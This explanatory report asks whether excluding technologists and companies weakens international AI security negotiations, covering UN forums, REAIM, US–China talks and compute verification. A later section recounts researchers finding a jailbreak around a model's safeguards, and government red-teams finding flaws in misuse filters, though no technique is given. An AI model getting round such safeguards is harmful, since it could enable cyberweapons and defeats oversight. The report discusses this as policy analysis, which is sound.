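# Whether excluding technologists and the private sector weakens international AI security negotiations

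## Which negotiations deal with AI and security, and who may take part in them?

In international negotiations on AI and security, governments try to agree on rules for weapons that choose their own targets, other military uses of AI, attacks on computer networks, and the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. These talks take place in several UN bodies, at summits that individual governments host, and between pairs of states, above all the United States and China.

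Diplomats run nearly all negotiations on AI and security, while companies and universities build most of the technology. Some talks are state-only forums, where only government delegations may attend, speak and decide. Others admit companies, universities, technical bodies or civil society groups as non-state participants, which UN texts call "stakeholders". Critics of state-only talks say they lack technical knowledge and the cooperation of the firms that build the systems. Defenders reply that the real obstacles are political, that companies bring their own interests, and that small closed talks move faster. The rules on access vary a good deal from forum to forum, although both sides tend to speak as if they were the same everywhere.

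### What the forums negotiate

The longest-running talks on AI weapons concern autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for several kinds of weapon. A Group of Governmental Experts (the CCW expert group) has led the work since 2017. It mainly debates whether these weapons need new regulation and, if so, whether that regulation should be legally or only politically binding (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). For 2024 to 2026, the group was tasked with drafting elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Its chair kept a "rolling text" defining these weapons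 and setting out how the laws of war apply to them, what states should prohibit or restrict, and who answers for their use. In November 2026, the parties gave the group two more years but no mandate to negotiate a treaty (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The UN General Assembly's informal exchanges covered military AI more broadly, including software that recommends targets or courses of action to commanders. A December 2025 resolution called for the three-day meeting, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. Strictly speaking, it was not a negotiation, and its only required product was a "factual summary". Small Wars Journal's *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026) traces the vague word "exchanges" to delegations that wanted to know what they were agreeing to.

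REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits held outside the UN. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the Netherlands started it to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers. The summits met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, and Kenya has offered to host the next one in April 2027. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) lists government, industry, academia and civil society as participants. The summits' statements are voluntary.

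The United States and China also talk about AI directly. Their officials held a first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and their leaders have since discussed the subject themselves. As in other bilateral talks, each government picks its own delegation.

Computer security has its own UN forum, the Global Mechanism. The subject has been on the UN's agenda since 1998, when Russia introduced a draft resolution on it, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* ("ICT" is the UN's term for information and communications technology). Temporary groups discussed it until July 2025, when states agreed to set up the Mechanism as a permanent body, and it began work in 2026. The Mechanism covers threats, norms of state behaviour, how international law applies, confidence-building, and help for countries with weak defences. AI is relevant because both attackers and defenders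 use it. The Mechanism meets in a yearly plenary and in two thematic groups, with a review conference every five years.

The table sets out the access rules of all five.

| Forum | Who may attend | Who may speak | Who decides, and by what rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | The 128 parties; as observers, other states, international organisations, civil society and academia | Parties; by established practice observers too, though Russia disputes when and how | The parties, by consensus |
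| General Assembly informal exchanges on military AI | All states, international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, academia, civil society, the technical community and industry | All of these | Nobody at the exchanges; the General Assembly can act on them later by majority vote |
| REAIM summits | Governments (the hosts did not invite Russia), companies, academics and civil society | All of these | Each government chooses whether to endorse the non-binding result |
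| US–China AI dialogue | The two governments' delegations | The two delegations | Both governments must agree |
| Global Mechanism on cyber security | All UN member states; at plenaries and review conferences, accredited non-state participants | States; non-state participants in dedicated sessions, and after states if time and the chair allow | Member states only, by consensus |

Despite its name, the CCW expert group is made up of the treaty's parties, not independent specialists, and each government decides whom to send. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes the group's meetings as also open to other states, international organisations, civil society and academia. That list does not mention companies, although Just Security describes the meetings as open to non-governmental actors in general.

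The Global Mechanism has the most elaborate admission rules. An outside organisation needs accreditation, meaning formal permission to attend. Non-governmental organisations that hold consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council need only tell the secretariat that they are interested. All other organisations apply under a non-objection rule, which lets a single state keep an applicant out. Businesses cannot hold consultative status, so a company applying in its own name is subject to this rule. Under the rules UNODA publishes, states should use objections "judiciously", and the chair has up to three months of consultations to resolve each one. The objecting state need not give reasons. If the consultations succeed, the chair may ask the states to admit the organisation, but admission requires consensus, so the objecting state can still block it. Accreditation lasts for the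 rest of the Mechanism's five-year cycle. In 2026, the Mechanism's first year, states used objections to block organisations.

### The consensus rule

Under a consensus rule, a meeting cannot adopt a text if any state formally objects. This is a little weaker than unanimity, because a state that dislikes the text can stay silent and let it pass. But any state willing to object and take the blame has a veto.

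Military powers value the rule for that reason. Governments with advanced weapons have more to lose from new restrictions than governments without them, and they are far outnumbered under majority voting. The resolution that set up the June exchanges, for example, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Small Wars Journal. The United States and Russia both voted against it, and in the CCW either could have blocked it alone. According to Just Security, this is why many large military states want to keep autonomous weapons in the CCW and out of the General Assembly. Just Security also suggests that a promise of consensus might make Washington and Moscow more willing to join a new UN process on military AI.

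The consensus rule can also be defended on grounds other than self-interest, because an agreement on autonomous weapons would restrain few of them if the states building them rejected it. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states still regarded the CCW as the most suitable forum, even though General Assembly decisions do not need consensus and more states can attend meetings in New York. Brazil has accepted that having all the major players take part is an advantage, but told the CCW's 2024 meeting that this should not excuse indefinite delay.

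Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has moved "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible" (cited in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Many other multilateral forums can settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but in the CCW any state can veto the agenda and the rules of procedure as well as the substance. At the parties' annual meetings in 2023 and 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the others agreed to restrict when observers could speak, and both meetings had to proceed in informal mode. The same dispute delayed the opening of the November 2026 review conference. A single state in a consensus forum can therefore largely decide whether outsiders may speak, even when nearly all the others want to hear them.

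### Four situations that "exclusion" runs together

When somebody says that technologists or companies are absent from a negotiation, any of four things may have happened.

Technologists and companies may be formally barred from a negotiation. This happens when a state objects to their attendance under the non-objection rule, and in bilateral meetings, which are open only to people the two governments bring.

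Companies may also have declined an invitation. The June 2026 exchanges were about as open as UN meetings get. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, wrote to academia, civil society, the technical community and industry, and quoted the resolution's promise of "full participation". The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Microsoft, the Turkish defence company HAVELSAN and the Indian drone maker ideaForge. If a firm with relevant knowledge chooses not to attend such a meeting, its knowledge is missing just as it would be under a ban, but changing the access rules won't bring it back.

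A third possibility is that outsiders attend but have no influence. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, describe a clear case. Observers followed the first days of the CCW's 2023 meeting but had to leave on the last day, when states discussed the draft report and decided its main item, the expert group's next mandate. Varella and Acheson write for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that was among those sent out. A year later, the expert group's chair was holding separate informal consultations for parties and for observers. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, records that Human Rights Watch said it regretted the split. Separate meetings for observers continued, and Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports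 on one held online in January 2026.

Finally, government delegations may include nobody who knows how the systems work. An analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, writing in Small Wars Journal, urges governments to send defence officials to talks on military AI and "not only their diplomats and lawyers", arguing that the people who own the policies and use the systems can say credibly what a military will and will not do. A state could fix this quickly by changing its own list of delegates, without involving outsiders.

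### Technologists and companies are different groups

The last of these situations is easy to confuse with the others because people often say "industry" when they mean "expertise". A technologist is someone with working knowledge of how AI or computer systems are built, tested or defended. Technologists work for universities, armies and ministries as well as companies.

Technologists and private-sector representatives overlapped only partly among the speakers listed for the June exchanges. The technical lead on AI at Kenya's defence ministry and an engineering academic from the Australian National University were technologists from outside the private sector. The co-founder and vice-president for engineering of ideaForge belonged to both groups. Microsoft sent its director of digital diplomacy, whose job is relations with governments.

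A government can therefore get technical knowledge by hiring engineers, or borrowing them from a university, without admitting a single company to the talks. But this does not secure industry buy-in, meaning the willingness of companies to accept a rule and carry it out beyond what anyone can force them to do. Conversely, a company's lobbyist may be able to speak for the company's intentions but know little about how its models behave.

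### The ladder of participation

Several levels of access lie between exclusion from a negotiation and full participation in it, and arguments about access are usually about one of these intermediate levels.

The lowest level of participation is the written submission. The Global Mechanism posts papers from non-state participants on its website, but delegations need not read them. The next level is presence in the room, which lets outsiders follow the argument and talk to delegates in the corridor. The third is the right to speak, and its terms vary. According to Varella, the conditions that Russia set out in 2024 would have allowed each non-governmental body one statement, in a special segment after states had finished discussing every item of substance. By then a statement could hardly affect the discussion. Austria and others held that, under the existing rules, observers were meant to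 take an active part in deliberations. At the June exchanges, non-governmental groups could address the topic of the session along with everybody else. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), for instance, was written for the session on proposed norms.

Invited experts have a higher standing, because the states have asked for their advice. Under its mandate for 2024 to 2026, the CCW expert group was to bring in legal, military and technological expertise. One of the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups also provides for "technical experts and other stakeholders", but the states have yet to decide what the experts will do there.

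An outsider gets the most access by joining a national delegation. Other states ordinarily have no say over whom a government puts in its delegation, so the non-objection rule does not apply. An engineer in a delegation can attend closed sessions, see each change to the draft, and point out technical mistakes before they reach the final text. But the engineer gives up independence, because delegates speak for the government and follow its instructions, whoever normally employs them.

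None of these outside participants gets a vote. The Global Mechanism's rules make negotiation and decision making "exclusive prerogatives of Member States" and the role of outsiders "strictly consultative". Although the June exchanges were open, their agenda still included the question of how to take in outside views "while preserving State-led decision making".

### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats also classify talks by the standing of the participants. Track 1 talks are between governments, and participants speak officially and can commit their states. The CCW, the Global Mechanism and the US–China dialogue are all Track 1. Talks that admit observers are still Track 1, because governments do the negotiating.

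Track 2 talks involve only outside experts, such as academics, retired officials and company researchers. They cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf, so they can try out ideas that an official could not openly suggest. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons.

Track 1.5 mixes serving officials with outside experts. The officials usually take part without formal instructions and can report what they learn to their ministries. Some meetings combine features of different tracks. A think tank organises the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence conference in Singapore, but defence ministers attend, and countries launched an initiative on protecting undersea infrastructure at the 2026 meeting. REAIM's discussions resemble Track 1.5, but only governments endorse the final documents.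 A state that keeps companies and researchers out of its Track 1 talks may still hear from them through the other two tracks, if somebody passes on what they say.

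## Why would leaving out technologists and companies weaken an agreement?

Unofficial talks do not always supply the knowledge that official ones lack. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) noted that foreign policy and military professionals made up most of the participants in recent US–China Track 2 dialogues on AI. They wanted more scientists and people from industry in the talks.

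Two works argue for involving different groups. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who both work at a US national laboratory, argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that Washington should work closely with frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, when it talks to Beijing about extreme risks. Neither work proposes giving outsiders a vote.

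### What negotiators may get wrong

Diplomats who do not know how a weapon works may write a definition that misses the weapons that worry them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, complain that proposed definitions of AI weapons often rely on extremes such as "full autonomy". One influential definition covers a system only if it expands its own abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. That leaves out most AI weapons in use or close to it, including Russia's Lancet, a drone that reportedly uses AI to find targets in Ukraine. Critics of the US definition say it is too broad, because it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead consider whether a system depends on machine learning that brings particular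 risks, such as failure in unfamiliar terrain, and whether it contributes to decisions about lethal force.

They partly blame the shortage of technical experts for the bad definitions. But they count REAIM, which invites companies and researchers, among the forums that have struggled to produce useful standards. A state that builds such weapons may also prefer a definition that leaves them out, and an engineer who points out the gap cannot make the state want to close it.

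Negotiators may also promise things that nobody can check. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked alike from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built equipment to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. According to Fujimoto and Benz, no comparable test can establish whether an advanced model would escalate a conflict.

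Verifying how much computing a developer uses is more promising, but the tools are not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring and enforcing AI rules. The ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. A treaty that relied on such meters could therefore go more than five years without working checks. Ansari, a computer engineer, adds that almost everyone who writes about these mechanisms comes from policy, law or political science and seldom asks whether anyone can build them.

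Technical change can also make a rule outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps). Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, a pace at which it grows sixteenfold during two years of negotiation. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the extra training for this can be very small while the gain in performance is large, so a limit on training alone would miss this gain.

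An engineer at the talks would probably have raised both problems. But diplomats can write a clause that requires regular review without predicting the future. The pace of change is therefore a stronger argument for a standing technical body that updates the rules than for seats at the original talks.

### What companies and poorer states add to the problem

Even well-informed diplomats need the firms that own the models and chips. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* reports that industry developed nearly 90 percent of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews monitoring proposals that would have chip producers report their sales and cloud companies report how much computing their customers use. Firms that first hear of such duties after governments sign an agreement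 may find them unworkable, interpret them as narrowly as the wording allows, or lobby against them at home.

Singer thinks officials should consult companies partly because developers can help Washington avoid accidentally disclosing intellectual property or national security information. For example, American and Chinese officials could usefully compare how they organise "red teams", the groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they should not share the specialist biological knowledge that goes into some models. When officials consult companies, they should keep the companies' own interests in mind.

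Finally, exclusion may hurt poorer states most. The United States and China can consult their own AI companies, but a government with no such companies and few specialists on its staff may depend on the experts it meets at the UN. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes negotiators from nine African countries who used AI to organise their priorities and find common ground. That suggests that small delegations can use outside help, but the example comes from climate talks. Even if these governments know less than others, they may not lose more from exclusion, because they have fewer AI companies for a treaty to restrict.

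### An illustration: declaring large training runs

Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare every training run of more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a 2023 US executive order used the same number. The government has since revoked the order. The treaty and the chip figures below are illustrative.

We assume each chip performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40 percent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Engineers call this share the chip's utilisation.

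Dividing 10^26 by 4×10^14 gives 2.5×10^11 seconds of work for a single chip. A hundred days is 8.64×10^6 seconds, so the run needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. The table shows what happens if the real rate is half or double the assumed one.

| Useful operations per second per chip | Chips needed to reach 10^26 in 100 days | Operations by 29,000 chips in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10^14 | about 58,000 | 5×10^25 |
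| 4×10^14 | about 29,000 | 10^26 |
| 8×10^14 | about 14,500 | 2×10^26 |

If inspectors assume the lowest rate when the developer achieves the middle one, they will calculate that 29,000 chips have reached only half the threshold and miss a run that has reached it. If they make the opposite mistake, they will accuse a developer that has kept the rule.

Inspectors can learn some of what they need from outside. Ansari lists electricity use, infrared images of data centres and the billing records of cloud companies, all of which help show how many chips are running. Software has also recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

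The developer knows much more, including the utilisation, the number format, when the run started and stopped, and whether the chips were training one model, running experiments or serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes that developers declare model weights, training code and data, with details of hardware use where the checks require them. Inspectors could then rerun part of the work to check it against the declaration, one of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Even developers may lack some of this information, because companies do not necessarily track the exact computation they use, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*.

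The drafters also have to settle what counts towards the total. A developer may train a model to just under the threshold and then fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training computation. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), instead sets a separate limit on training after the main run. The treaty also has to define "AI hardware" and chip-manufacturing equipment, and it leaves a fuller list of that equipment to an annex.

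The threshold is partly a political choice. Engineers can calculate how many chips it corresponds to, but states have to decide how much danger they will accept. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for agreements on AI. Four would ban all training above a set threshold, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. On the assumptions above, the lowest threshold corresponds to about 290 chips running for 100 days, and the highest to about 290,000 chips running for the same time.

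The example supports the claim about expertise more strongly than the claim about including companies in the negotiations. Somebody has to tell the drafters that utilisation can double or halve the result, but that person can work for a ministry. A treaty can also require the developer's government to make it hand over the necessary records, even if the company takes no part in the negotiations.

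### Can governments hire the expertise?

Some governments already employ people who test advanced models, including at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both organizations tested early versions of a system that Anthropic uses to stop people misusing its models. Anthropic acknowledges in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that they found a range of vulnerabilities, so officials can find flaws that the developer has missed.

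However, the testers relied on access that Anthropic chose to give them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but notes that all its arrangements with the leading developers are voluntary and that it cannot block a release. The paper describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who know most about models often have little power over decisions. China's nearest counterpart to CAISI is a network of institutions that does not itself test models.

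Hiring from industry has its own difficulties. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. A government can also give technical staff too much influence. Mittelsteadt (2023) warns in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that policy led only by technologists will have blind spots.

Public institutes answer much of the argument about missing knowledge, at least for governments that can afford them and consult them before they negotiate.

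### Can governments force companies to cooperate?

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, May 2026) argued that the Trump administration had no authority to make companies submit frontier models for vetting. An executive order on June 2 accordingly set up a voluntary scheme, and ten days later the government used a different power.

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both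 models for all customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the legal basis as plausible but uncertain. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the controls on the company's response to the government's concerns. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

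The order took the model off the market within hours, so a government does not need a company's consent to do this. Repairing the safeguards, however, required the company's technical work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked closely with the government while training a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards. Rozenshtein had pointed out that an order covering foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed for the repair.

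The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing them, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Pressure therefore produced promises of cooperation, but officials would find the promised work hard to supervise in detail because it includes tasks such as looking for problems that nobody has reported yet. The government learned of this jailbreak because another company came forward.

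Compulsion may also weaken foreign trust in a country's AI. A technology industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The source had an interest in saying so, but some European lawmakers drew a similar conclusion and called for more European independence in AI. Most governments could not have given such an order, because the companies are not under their jurisdiction.

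A Just Security commentary on the June 2 order objects that a voluntary scheme cannot bind an unwilling developer. A treaty would probably need both legal duties and willing companies. Governments can order companies to withdraw a model or submit records, but they depend on willing staff for early warnings, repairs and an honest account of what the records leave out.

### The rival explanation

The main alternative explanation is that talks on AI and security fail because states want different things. A government that expects to gain a military advantage from AI has a reason to refuse limits even if its delegation understands the technology well. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the objection that arms control cannot change conflicting interests, and they note that inspections can expose military weaknesses to an adversary. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads,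 expired in February 2026, although both countries had decades of experience in verifying such limits.

Wide participation does not remove these conflicts either. In July 2026, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together with companies, academics and civil society. Brookings covered that meeting in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The two explanations can both be true of the same negotiation. States may refuse a limit because they fear that the other side will cheat, and better verification can reduce that fear. Engineers might design a check that confirms the size of a training run without revealing the model. This would help governments that want an agreement but distrust each other, though it would not sway one that wants no limits. Asia Society similarly argues that mistrust is still a fundamental problem in the US–China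 talks, but that the two countries can waste even the moments when their leaders want to cooperate if they lack capable institutions.

The best evidence for the argument that exclusion weakens agreements would be a comparison showing that the same states, negotiating on similar subjects, did better with experts than without them. Failing that, a drafting history could show that states corrected a technical mistake in a text after an outsider pointed it out. For companies, the test would be whether firms consulted on a rule carried it out better than firms that weren't. The argument would be weaker if talks with plenty of experts kept stalling over the same political disputes, or if talks among states alone produced rules that worked.

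Comparisons of open and closed talks are hard to interpret because governments may admit outsiders mainly when they already expect to agree. Open talks would then succeed more often even if the outsiders contributed nothing.

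## Did a lack of technical experts stall the US–China talks on AI?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They reached no agreement and did not hold a second round before Joe Biden left office. Several American analysts have since blamed the choice of delegates, saying that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats, but the official accounts of the meeting only partly support this explanation.

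### What happened in Geneva

The Geneva meeting followed from a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, where Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "government experts" to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The table combines the White House statement on the Geneva meeting with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, which the website Geopolitechs translated.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
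| Who led | Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology; Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Who else sent officials | The Commerce Department | The ministries of science and of industry, the Cyberspace Administration, the state economic planning commission, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
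| What it reported raising | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy; misuse of AI, including by China; the need to keep talking | AI should be people-centred, safe and fair; the UN should lead on global governance; a protest at US restrictions on Chinese AI |

Each side also described how it manages AI risks at home. According to the Chinese account, both recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks and reaffirmed what their leaders had agreed in San Francisco. Geopolitechs summed up the result as "no agreement or material outcome".

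Both governments had low expectations for the talks, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), which the Singapore research school RSIS published a week after they took place. The paper described the participants as mid-level officials and the meeting as useful mainly as a precedent. The disappointment was that nothing followed the talks, which had not broken down over a draft.

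### Did Beijing send only diplomats?

Three American think tanks published versions of the common account in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a "mismatch" between a team of American technical experts and a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* says that Beijing sent non-technical people from its Foreign Ministry, which "greatly limited the substance of the dialogue". McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, is the bluntest. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire writes that the Americans outlined the greatest shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about export controls on AI chips.

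The three differ on some details. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, a subject neither government mentions in its account. R Street says the formal talks began in 2023, the year the leaders agreed to hold them.

The White House list is stronger evidence against the common account, because on its own it suggests that China sent the more technical team. Four of the six Chinese bodies on it work outside foreign policy, including the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots and other generative AI in China. For the American side, it names only the White House and two government departments, and the two men in charge held policy posts.

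But the list of ministries doesn't show how many technologists each side brought, and outsiders can't check because neither government named its other delegates. A science ministry can send an engineer who has tested models or someone from its international office whose job is much like a diplomat's. The Commerce Department could have sent someone from its new AI safety institute or someone who worked on chip controls.

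McGuire's old job gives his account some weight, but he wants Washington to tighten export controls, and his case for that is stronger if China wasted the last talks. His account and the White House list can both be right if the technical ministries attended but the Foreign Ministry, which chaired for China, did most of the talking.

Neither government reported bringing anyone from a company, an AI laboratory or a university to Geneva. In the common account, the problem was the officials Beijing chose, not the absence of outsiders. The talks are therefore evidence about technical knowledge within governments, but they provide almost no evidence about whether companies should take part.

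### Cause or symptom?

Beijing's team may have been less technical than Washington's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this mismatch is why the discussions "veered into political and trade concerns." For example, an American might describe a way of testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A Chinese official who had never seen such a test could not say whether it would work or how Chinese laboratories test for this, and so might return to the trade and technology restrictions in the briefing papers. On this reading, better-matched delegations would have kept the conversation on AI risks. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington to match any senior politicians Beijing sends and also bring qualified experts from the relevant agencies.

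McGuire interprets the same meeting in the opposite way. He thinks China values such dialogues mainly as a way to obtain technology it needs to catch up, and he points out that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. A government that wants relief from chip controls will naturally send people who can argue for it. The choice of delegates would then be a result of what Beijing wanted, and adding engineers would have changed little. McGuire also cites China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control with the United States.

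In both readings, China was the side that brought politics into the talks. But according to the White House's own statement, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, which is not a neutral technical topic.

Beijing's instructions to its delegates would be the best evidence for choosing between the two readings. If the delegates had orders to protest about chips no matter who else attended, McGuire is probably right. Minutes of the talks would also help, because they might show that the Americans asked detailed questions about testing that nobody on the Chinese side could answer, or that someone could have answered but kept quiet. Neither government has published such records.

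RSIS noted that China and the United States had both supported the statements from the REAIM summit in The Hague and the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. This suggests that Beijing will discuss AI risks even when it has no prospect of winning chip concessions. But those were large meetings that produced general principles, which are easy to agree to. The best test would be another bilateral meeting with engineers on both sides and the chip controls still in place.

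Despite their different readings, McGuire and MacCarthy and Schonander all want the talks to cover only AI safety and leave out export controls. They disagree about what Washington should do outside the talks. McGuire wants a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter controls, so that China falls far enough behind to see limits on American AI as worth negotiating for. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical staff from both countries to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its own precautions conditional on the other's.

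None of the three think tanks is calling for a treaty now. R Street fears one, arguing that an unverifiable treaty would hold back an honest country while a dishonest one pulled ahead. It wants engineers at the talks partly because it worries that finance officials would sign commitments that look good at a summit. Adding technical experts might therefore lead to fewer agreements, if the experts concluded that compliance couldn't be verified.

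### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi themselves produced the first concrete result of the two countries' discussions of AI when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had already made the same commitment alone in 2022, and a State Department official publicly urged China to match it shortly before the Geneva meeting, according to RSIS.

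The leaders agreed on a statement about human control of nuclear strikes while American chip controls were still in force, so the dispute over those controls did not rule out every agreement on AI. The statement was a single sentence with no inspections attached, and the leaders did not need much technical help to agree on it. A more demanding text would have required such help. For example, the statement does not say whether a strike is under human control if a president personally orders it after an AI system has selected which radar signals to show the president's advisers.

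McGuire calls the statement sensible but doubts that it can serve as a model, because there is no other military capability where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander are more hopeful, but they point out that the two sides had little to bargain over. Each already wanted to keep humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons, so they only had to negotiate when and where to say so. The episode shows that leaders can agree on AI without much visible technical support when they give up nothing by doing so, but not whether they could reach an agreement that required concessions.

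### The Treasury takes over

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the turning point that led to the next round of talks was Anthropic's announcement on April 7, 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic instead shared it with selected organisations to help them strengthen their defences. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Anthropic was therefore deciding who in China could study the model before the two governments had agreed to discuss such models.

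Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on May 19 that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue. Two months later, the governments had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

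Bessent led for the Americans, and R Street objected that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". A senior American official said it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were already in charge of relations with China, according to ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), which relayed an Axios report. The same report described Bessent as trusted by the private sector, so he may have brought some of the industry's views into the talks, although nobody has shown that he did.

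In Geneva, the Americans had at least put technology officials in charge. In the later talks, the treasury secretary led their side, opposite He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles China's trade talks. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, had warned that senior politicians would help only if both sides also brought "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise into the room".

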